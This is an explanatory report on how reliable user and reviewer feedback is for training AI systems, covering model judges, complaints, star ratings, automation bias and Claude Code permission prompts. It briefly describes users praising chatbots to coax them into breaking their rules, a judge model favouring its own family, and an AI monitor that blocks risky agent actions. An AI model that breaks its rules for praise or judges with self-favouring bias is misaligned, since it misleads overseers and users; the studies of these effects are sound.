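When the real outcome arrives too late, a developer can simulate it. *RLHS* (2025) describes showing evaluators a simulated future before they give feedback. In three advice-giving tasks and experiments with people, this produced more useful models than immediate feedback. The method depends on a realistic simulation, which is harder to achieve when consequences unfold over many stages.

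Expert audits can reveal errors that users miss, but experts are scarce. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes making more use of their grades by training a cheaper model to imitate them. As the main model improves, experts grade a fresh batch of its outputs and the developer updates the imitator. In the experiments, however, the "expert" was a model. Real experts also disagree with one another, as the clinicians' edits showed.

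Experts can accomplish more by measuring how reliable a signal is than by supplying all the training data. Suppose they check a random sample of 200 conversations in which the user thanked the AI and find 160 failures. The true failure rate is then very likely between about 74% and 86%, which is precise enough to show that the developer should not train on thanks.

*Judgments by other models* are inexpensive, and a model can inspect steps that users never see. Bodhwani and colleagues gave a model judge the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions. Only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. When the judge was given only the conversation, 32.7% of those it accepted had failed. But on the harder sample that people had rated, 47.6% of the conversations accepted by the judge with the goal and action record had failed.

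Model judges have biases of their own. One from Anthropic's Claude family favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a judge from OpenAI. Kongsilp's much larger teacher model, which labelled the reader's training examples, mistook about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions for approval, although it had written them. Using several judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. When two agents were nearly equal, Bodhwani and colleagues' best judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, and so did the average of four judges. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close cut the error rate on the other pairs to 14.8%, but someone still has to decide the unranked pairs another way.

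## Which signal tells the model more

Suppose 70% of a tool's suggestions are correct, and a careful reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, that is 665 of the 700 correct ones and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted suggestions are correct. A hurried reviewer accepts 98% of the correct suggestions and 90% of the wrong ones, or 686 correct and 270 wrong. Only 72% of the suggestions this reviewer accepts are correct, compared with 70% of all suggestions.

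Information theory gives a way to compare the two reviewers. Its unit is the *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a suggestion has probability p of being correct, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Before any review, the uncertainty is H(0.7), or 0.88 bits. After the careful reviewer's decision, it is 0.41 bits if they accepted the suggestion and 0.55 if they rejected it. They accept 72.5% of suggestions, so the average is 0.725 × 0.41 + 0.275 × 0.55, or 0.45 bits. Each decision therefore removes 0.88 − 0.45 = 0.43 bits on average. For the hurried reviewer, the same calculation gives an average remaining uncertainty of 0.86 bits, so each decision removes only 0.02.

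| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted, out of 700 | 665 | 686 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 300 | 60 | 270 |
| Chance of being correct after an acceptance | 92% | 72% |
| Chance of being correct after a rejection | 13% | 32% |
| Information per decision | 0.43 bits | 0.02 bits |

The hurried reviewer rejects only 44 suggestions in 1,000, but those rejections supply about 95% of the information in the log. A rejected suggestion has a 32% chance of being correct, compared with 70% before review. A developer who suspects hurried reviewing might therefore keep the rejections and give the acceptances little weight. Imitating the accepted suggestions would improve little on imitating unreviewed ones, since 28% of them are wrong, compared with 30% without review.

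### A few good answers or many poor ones

About 21 of the hurried reviewer's decisions provide as much information as one of the careful reviewer's. A company with enough hurried users could make up the difference if it knows roughly how often they err and if they do not all miss the same mistakes.

Video apps face an extreme version of this choice. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. That yields less than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view produces a watch time. Even if an answer carried 0.43 bits and a watch time only 0.02, the watch times would contain hundreds of times more information in total. But they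 could also share a bias, for example if irritating videos tend to hold people's attention, and in ordinary training that bias would overwhelm the few answers that might correct it.

Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the answers a small separate set of weights that the behavioural data cannot change. The main ranking model uses their output, and a further training step moves its rankings towards those the answers imply. In a week-long test in two parts of the app, training on very few answers produced small gains: the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5%.

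The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it misses people who swipe away at once. Viewers who are unsure can choose "Uncertain", so the company counts fewer guesses as opinions.

### How much detail the feedback gives

Both reviewers in the calculation could only accept or reject. A person who explains what is wrong provides more information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much more a model can use. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had another model plant a fault in each by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. For example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database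 might lose the condition that limits it to inactive ones.

The model that planted each fault also wrote three short messages like those a user might type. One explained how to fix the fault, another pointed out the fault without giving a fix, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with or without a message, and a stronger model checked whether the fault was gone.

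| What the model was told | Faults repaired, smaller model | Faults repaired, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| That the answer was wrong | 59.5% (+10.3) | 89.7% (+3.4) |
| What the problem was | 65.9% (+16.7) | 92.8% (+6.5) |
| How to fix it | 80.8% (+31.6) | 95.6% (+9.3) |

These messages correspond roughly to a rejection, a complaint and a correction. For both models, telling the model only that it was wrong produced about a third of the gain from the full explanation. It can also mislead the model. In one breakdown, the larger model repaired 84.8% of the swapped causes and effects when told nothing, and 79.6% when told it was wrong.

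The full explanation reduced failures by a similar proportion in both models, though the larger model's gain looks much smaller because it had fewer failures to fix. Without help, the larger model failed on 13.7% of the answers, and the explanation reduced that by 9.3 points, or about two thirds. The smaller model failed on 50.8%, and the explanation reduced that by 31.6 points, or a little over three fifths. So a better model needs feedback less often, but benefits about as much when it does.

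Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about training. The messages were always accurate, because the model that wrote them had planted the fault, whereas a real user may complain about something that was right. Also, the models only revised their answers on the spot and were not trained on the feedback, so the experiment measures how much useful information a message contains but not how much a model would retain from it.

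Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the measured repair rate from 26% to 53% for the smaller model and from 70% to 89% for the larger one. They had first removed about half of the complaints they found because these applied only to the person making them, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The figures for real complaints are also much less certain than those for planted faults. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators' agreement with the automatic check was 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real complaints.

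### Are real complaints too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2025. They took 1,000 conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, each with a message that a program had classified as a complaint. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, then wrote two new answers to each request, one from scratch and one using the original answer and the complaint. A reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

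They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from the WildBench benchmark. Higher scores are better on both.

| Conversations, and model trained | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
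|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison site, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Comparison site, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

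Praise was a risky signal too. On the comparison site, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people trying to talk the chatbot into breaking its rules. They praised it when it complied, to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained on those praised answers would reward the chatbot for breaking its rules. On WildChat, where people were mostly doing everyday tasks, the praised answers followed the best-written requests, so praise meant different things on the two sites.

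Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback was useful but the evaluation failed to detect this. They asked a strong model to choose between two revisions, one made with feedback and one without. When the larger model revised answers with planted faults, the judging model chose the revision made without feedback more often (38% against 27%, with the rest ties), although more of the revisions made without feedback still contained the fault. They then looked only at pairs in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault. The judging model chose that revision in 54.6% of the pairs with planted faults and 34% of those from real conversations.

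Their explanation is that a model tends to miss the same faults when judging answers as when writing them. If it cannot find a mistake when asked to improve an answer, it will probably also miss that mistake when comparing two answers, and choose the one with the better style. To test this, they had the larger model judge the smaller model's revisions. The larger model chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. Using a model as the judge would therefore make user feedback look least valuable when it adds information the model lacked.

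The reply is persuasive about comparisons in which the judge can't see the complaint, and it may explain much of the 19% figure. It explains the 48% less well, because the reward model had the complaint in that case. A difference between the studies' designs may matter more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' two revisions both start from the same faulty answer, so only the feedback differs. In the earlier study, the answer written with the complaint also drew on a weak chatbot's first attempt, while the competing answer was written from scratch. The poor draft may have made the revision worse, however good the complaint was.

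Some of the noise may also have come from the program that looked for complaints. When Liu and colleagues checked it against their own labels for whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were correct, and it found only 36% of all the feedback messages.

The training results remain unexplained. A language model scored both benchmarks, so the same blind spot could have lowered the scores, but nobody has shown that it did. Kleine Buening and colleagues got small gains from training directly on users' follow-ups, which suggests that models can learn something from real complaints, though how much is still unknown.

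### Star ratings and search queries at eBay

The most direct comparison of user judgments with behavioural data is *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), which used English-to-Spanish translations of product titles on the shopping site eBay. Visitors who moved the mouse over a translated title could see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. They left 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

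Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations that visitors had rated. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the visitors' (−0.05). For a packet of bean seeds in three colours, visitors gave the translation one star and the experts gave it 4.66. The experts did not agree much with one another either (0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance), so even a professional may find it hard to rate a translated string of keywords. A bad photograph, a disappointing product or a late delivery might also influence visitors' ratings.

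The researchers used these ratings as rewards to see whether a model could still learn from them. They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. The original model scored 28.38. It scored 28.19 after training on the star ratings and the same after training on the same translations with the ratings shuffled, so the real ratings were no more useful than random ones.

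In another experiment, selecting translations by their star ratings made little difference. The researchers trained the model to imitate only translations with five stars, and its score rose to 34.35. Training on a random selection of the same size, regardless of stars, gave 34.16, and using every translation in the log gave 34.47.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 28.38 |
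| Logged translations, chosen at random | 34.16 |
| Logged translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| All logged translations | 34.47 |
| Translations logged with searches, plus a reward for matching the query | 34.52 |

About 5.8 of the 6 points gained from the five-star translations were therefore available without any feedback. The original model's training data came from sources such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles, and included no product titles. eBay's existing system had produced the logged translations, so training on them taught the new model what a title looks like in Spanish and which words sellers use. Without the random selection for comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the star ratings with the whole improvement. A company that trains on accepted outputs and reports a better model could be making the same mistake, unless it also trains a model on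 a random sample of its log.

The behavioural data came from eBay searches. A shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English to find matching products and shows their titles in Spanish, and the shopper clicks one. In a search for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), the system correctly translated "candado" as "lock", but translated "lock" in the product title as "cerradura", a different Spanish word for a lock. The researchers rewarded the model for each word of the title that matched the query, so it could learn to use "candado" instead.

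This produced the best model, with a BLEU score of 34.52. Imitating all the translations in the same search log, without the reward, gave 34.39, so general quality improved only slightly. The share of query words that appeared in the titles rose more, from 63.2% to 68.1%, though the training also rewarded this. Selecting the clicked titles that contained every word of the query was no better than selecting clicked titles at random. The useful information was the shopper's own choice of words, so this signal is more like a small correction to the translation than a vote on it. The researchers also had to discard 85% of the search records to avoid errors from translating the query.

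In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018), some of eBay's researchers then proposed asking users to highlight the correct parts of a translation. Most users don't know both languages well enough to rate a whole sentence, but they can often tell that a phrase makes sense beside the product's photograph. With simulated users, training on the highlighted phrases scored 2.6 BLEU points higher than training on feedback about whole sentences for English to Spanish, and 0.7 points higher for German to English.

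They also simulated users who made mistakes, which gives some idea of how to trade the quantity of feedback against its accuracy. For English to Spanish, perfect highlighting scored 38.8. The score fell to 38.1 when users missed half of the correct words, and also when only 10% of the words they marked were wrong. When half the marks were wrong, the score was 35.6, the same as with no feedback. In this task, at least, it was better for users to leave a word unmarked than to guess.

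### Acceptance, persistence and reported productivity

*Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* found that how often developers accepted suggestions matched their own reports of productivity better than how often suggestions survived in the program for ten minutes, although survival ought to be better evidence of quality. For each of 2,047 Copilot users, the researchers averaged the answers to 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and looked for the usage measure that tracked this average best.

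Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. Every measure of persistence did worse, and persistence over longer periods generally did worse than over shorter ones. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that code can be useful as a template even if it is later changed. A programmer who accepts ten lines and rewrites half of them may have saved more effort than one who accepts a single obvious line and leaves it unchanged, but a reward based on persistence would favour the obvious line.

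A correlation of 0.24 is weak, however. Differences in acceptance rate account for only about 6% of the variation in reported productivity. The survey also measured how productive people felt, and someone who likes the tool may both accept more suggestions and report higher productivity. The study found that, across developers, those who accept more of their suggestions tend to feel slightly more productive with Copilot. But training feedback has to separate good suggestions from bad ones shown to the same developer, and the study did not test whether acceptance does that.

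Acceptance also depends on things unrelated to the suggestion. Among users in the United States, the acceptance rate was 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, although the model did not change during the study. People may do easier or more enjoyable programming in their own time, or they may check suggestions less. A developer who trains on these decisions without adjusting for the time of day will treat part of that difference as a difference in quality.

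### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have far more passive data than anyone else, and researchers have compared that data with users' stated wishes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts from each user's feed, which Twitter had ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

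People preferred Twitter's engagement-ranked posts to a simple list of recent posts by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. When the posts were political, they liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-ranked posts also contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when it ranks by engagement, so time spent did not match what people said they wanted.

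Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that reached a similar result by asking about values instead of posts. The researchers scored each person and the posts in their feeds on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts that went against a person's values were more likely than others to appear in the feed that X selects for them. People often reply to a post because they are angry about it, and a system that counts replies as interest then shows them similar posts.

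Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by each reader's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from. With more, they might have found civil posts from opponents that people were glad to read.

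Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports an attempt to use both kinds of data. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, which inferred interest from behaviour. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers. Its inputs included the main system's predictions of how the viewer would behave, so the behavioural data supplied most of the detail and the survey answers determined how the model interpreted it. The new model's matches were right 63.2% of the time, and it found 66.1% of the videos that interested people, up from 45.4%.

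Engagement and stated interest do not always conflict. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. On Facebook, the survey helped the system find niche videos that people both liked and watched. But on Twitter, the conflict was strongest for political posts, which people can find gripping but unpleasant.

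### Why "explicit" is the wrong dividing line

These results suggest that neither explicit nor implicit feedback is generally better. Among the explicit signals, eBay's star ratings gave the model no useful information, while Facebook's survey answers improved the feed. Among the implicit ones, search queries helped a little and angry replies were misleading.

It is more useful to ask whether the action served the person's own task, and whether they were able to judge what the developer wants the model to learn. An eBay shopper gained nothing by rating a translation, and few shoppers could have rated one well. A Spanish speaker looking for a bicycle lock typed a query as part of the search, and knew what to call the lock. An angry reply to a post also serves a purpose, but a developer misreads it by treating it as a judgment about whether the person wants more such posts.

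Surveys are a partial exception. Answering one doesn't help viewers watch a video, and most people ignore it. But viewers know better than anyone else whether a video interested them, and answering takes only a tap, so some will do it honestly anyway. The same people would be much worse at rating the accuracy of a medical video, even in an identical survey.

Both considerations affect the reviewer's error rates in the opening calculation. Reviewers who know more can catch more wrong suggestions, and those with something at stake are more likely to try. The answer can therefore differ between parts of the same email. A salesperson can usually tell whether a greeting suits the customer but may have no idea whether the warehouse can deliver on Friday, so a developer could reasonably train on the salesperson's changes to the greeting but not treat an unchanged delivery date as evidence that the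 date is correct.

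## Whether reviewers examine what they approve

The main difference between the two reviewers in the calculation above was that the careful one accepted 20% of wrong suggestions and the hurried one accepted 90%. A company can't tell from an ordinary log which kind of reviewer it has, because the log doesn't record which suggestions were wrong. To find out, researchers give people suggestions that the researchers already know are wrong.

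*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots came to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resulting mistakes. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, they follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Some people have the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is right more often than they are.

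### Counting the mistakes that people let through

The usual test is to mix known mistakes, or *seeded errors*, into a series of suggestions and count how many of the mistakes people accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

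Some people would have made the same mistake without the machine, so a study of automation bias also needs a baseline. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors talked to simulated patients with conditions that are hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in about half of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 16 of the 57 percentage points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance in a study this small. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

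The 16 points measure how much harm the assistant adds, so they are the right figure for deciding whether it is safe. A developer who wants to train on doctors' decisions needs the 57%, because an accepted wrong diagnosis is a bad training example whether the assistant caused the doctor's mistake or the doctor would have made it anyway.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission first by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

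A high approval rate alone is weak evidence about whether users read the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe. If users should refuse 3% of prompts, someone who reads every prompt and refuses the right ones will approve 97%, and so will someone who refuses 3% at random.

Anthropic tested whether people read the permission prompts they approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text (approving it did no damage). Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, but they are consistent with people ceasing to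 read prompts when there are many.

Overall, these testers did slightly better than the hurried reviewer, who rejected one wrong suggestion in ten, but they did worse after 50 prompts. If they refused safe commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which real users refuse prompts, then an approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11% overall and about 2% after 50 prompts.

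The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy their own work, which may have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since it published the results to explain why it was making *auto mode* standard. This mode replaces most permission prompts with an AI check that blocks risky actions. The check caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed.

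The comparison is with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In March, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 risky actions drawn from real sessions, and warned against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August article reports that, among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

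By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A log of approvals therefore leaves out many commands that people never looked at, and a developer can't treat those commands as approved just because nobody objected.

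### Plans and interruptions

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, but the same users refuse only 3% of individual commands. This suggests that the unit of review matters. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted while changing direction is still easy. A permission prompt may show a line of technical code in the middle of a task, and the user has to work out what it does and how it fits into the whole. The user may see a hundred more of these prompts that day.

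However, the 39% does not measure how well people catch mistakes. Some users probably reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want more detail. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. To separate these explanations, someone would have to seed errors in plans, as Anthropic did in commands.

People may also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 or more. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead.

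Both changes may have more mundane explanations. Manual approval was the default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier repost, 2026) notes that some people may simply have changed the setting to suit them once they knew the product. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas someone who uses automatic approval has to interrupt it. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals.

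For training, an interruption is probably better evidence than an approved prompt, since the person had to notice something and act without being asked. But the hours between interruptions are hard to interpret, because the user may have been watching and found nothing wrong, or may have been away.

### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Doctors increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, a task that closely resembles the salesperson's email. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on a 2025 study in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained a serious mistake. One dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed. At least 65% of the doctors missed each mistake, and only one doctor corrected all four.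 Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed the mistake, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and still left the mistake in. Developers who train on edits therefore can't be sure that someone who changed the greeting and shortened a paragraph also checked the medical advice.

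The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less attentive. If so, people may check even less in everyday use, where serious mistakes are probably much rarer than four in 18. But doctors in real clinics do not accept every draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. This does not show that they checked the drafts they used, and some unused drafts were not rejections, because the system wrote a draft for every message and 80% of the messages got no reply.

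### Wrong advice in diagnosis

How often doctors follow wrong advice also depends on how the AI presents it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of help from GPT-4 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). The third column of the table shows how often the radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. A range means the figure depended on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong.

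| What the AI showed | Cases it got wrong, out of 20 | Wrong diagnoses followed | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5 | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 7 | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the last improvement in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance. When the AI's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it far more often if it came in a list of five, though that format might seem the safest because it reminds the doctor of other possibilities. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since the AI made different mistakes in each format and the extra ones in the list format may have been more tempting. Still, an acceptance rate from one screen design may be a poor guide to how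 carefully people would review the same suggestions in another.

Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other half. Those averages cover all six cases, so if accuracy was unaffected in the three cases without planted errors, it must have fallen by nearly 30 points in the other three. About 70% of the doctors in each group had consulted the AI, according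 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

People can sometimes recognise bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but that people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow it. Acceptance therefore usually gives developers some information about whether a suggestion was right, though much less than they would like.

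But people may also accept a suggestion they doubt. In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them anyway. Checking may have seemed like too much work, or impossible with the information they had. A recommendation can also change the consequences a person expects from a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Perhaps judges who release someone on an algorithm's advice expect less blame if the decision goes wrong. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation only to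 avoid blame, and the log would still record it as agreement.

### Reviewers who did check

Some reviewers often correct an AI and can explain why. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan. For each item in the marking scheme, an AI tool highlighted the relevant sentences of a student's essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants reversed 11.3% of the judgments and kept the rest. The comment boxes started empty, so students saw an AI comment only if a teaching assistant added it.

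In interviews, the assistants said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. They adopted comments that were specific and well phrased. They added hints when a student was nearly right, and cut comments that were too long to be read. When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, they replaced several small comments with one broader one. The tool saved them no marking time, as one would expect if they were checking its suggestions.

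The assistants also made more corrections when the AI's work was worse. On first drafts, they reversed 4.74 judgments per essay in the first assignment and 0.67 in the second, which had a clearer marking scheme. Growing complacency probably does not explain the drop, because the groups swapped between assignments, so the assistants who used the AI for the second had not used it for the first.

Lu and colleagues did not seed any errors, so they could not measure how many mistakes the assistants missed, but another part of the study allows a rough estimate. An expert marked 60 of the essays and agreed on 84.6% of judgments with an AI grader that worked in the same way. If the AI was wrong about the other 15.4%, and the assistants corrected 11.3%, they caught at most about three quarters of its mistakes. Three quarters would still be far better than the 13.6% caught in Anthropic's test.

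Even these assistants corrected only what affected the result. They fixed the AI's judgments because they used them to give marks, but they moved the highlighting on the essays only 11 times in the whole course because they needed it only to find the right passage. A developer who treated unmoved highlighting as approved would be training on something that nobody had reviewed. The assistants were also glad that the AI tended to be too strict. Even a conscientious reviewer among them expected to make omission errors if the AI was too lenient: "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

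The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who investigated more of the cases that faulty software had scored too low, also seem to have avoided many such errors. The software labelled some cases for mandatory investigation, which a worker could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. When a case should have had this label, workers were about as likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even when one of the scores was more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale. They were less successful with false alarms. They were somewhat more sceptical of wrong labels, but still investigated 57% of the cases that should not have had the label, compared with 66% of all labelled cases.

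### Whether overrides are right

Overriding an AI suggestion shows that a reviewer was paying attention, but not that they were right. To tell whether they were right, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the reviewer had accepted the suggestion.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked this out for bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. An algorithm gives them risk scores and a recommendation, which they often override.

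Some judges override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, or fewer, than it recommends. That is a difference in policy, not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, lowest risk first

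Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 (20%) miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 (15%) would have done so had the judge released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, then Δ is 5 percentage points, and the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm.

The judge kept some of those low-scoring defendants in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But cases reach the judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges deal with similar defendants. The researchers traced how the misconduct rate among low-scoring defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extended that trend to estimate the rate if all of them had been released.

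By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the judges probably weren't just more concerned about one kind of misconduct.

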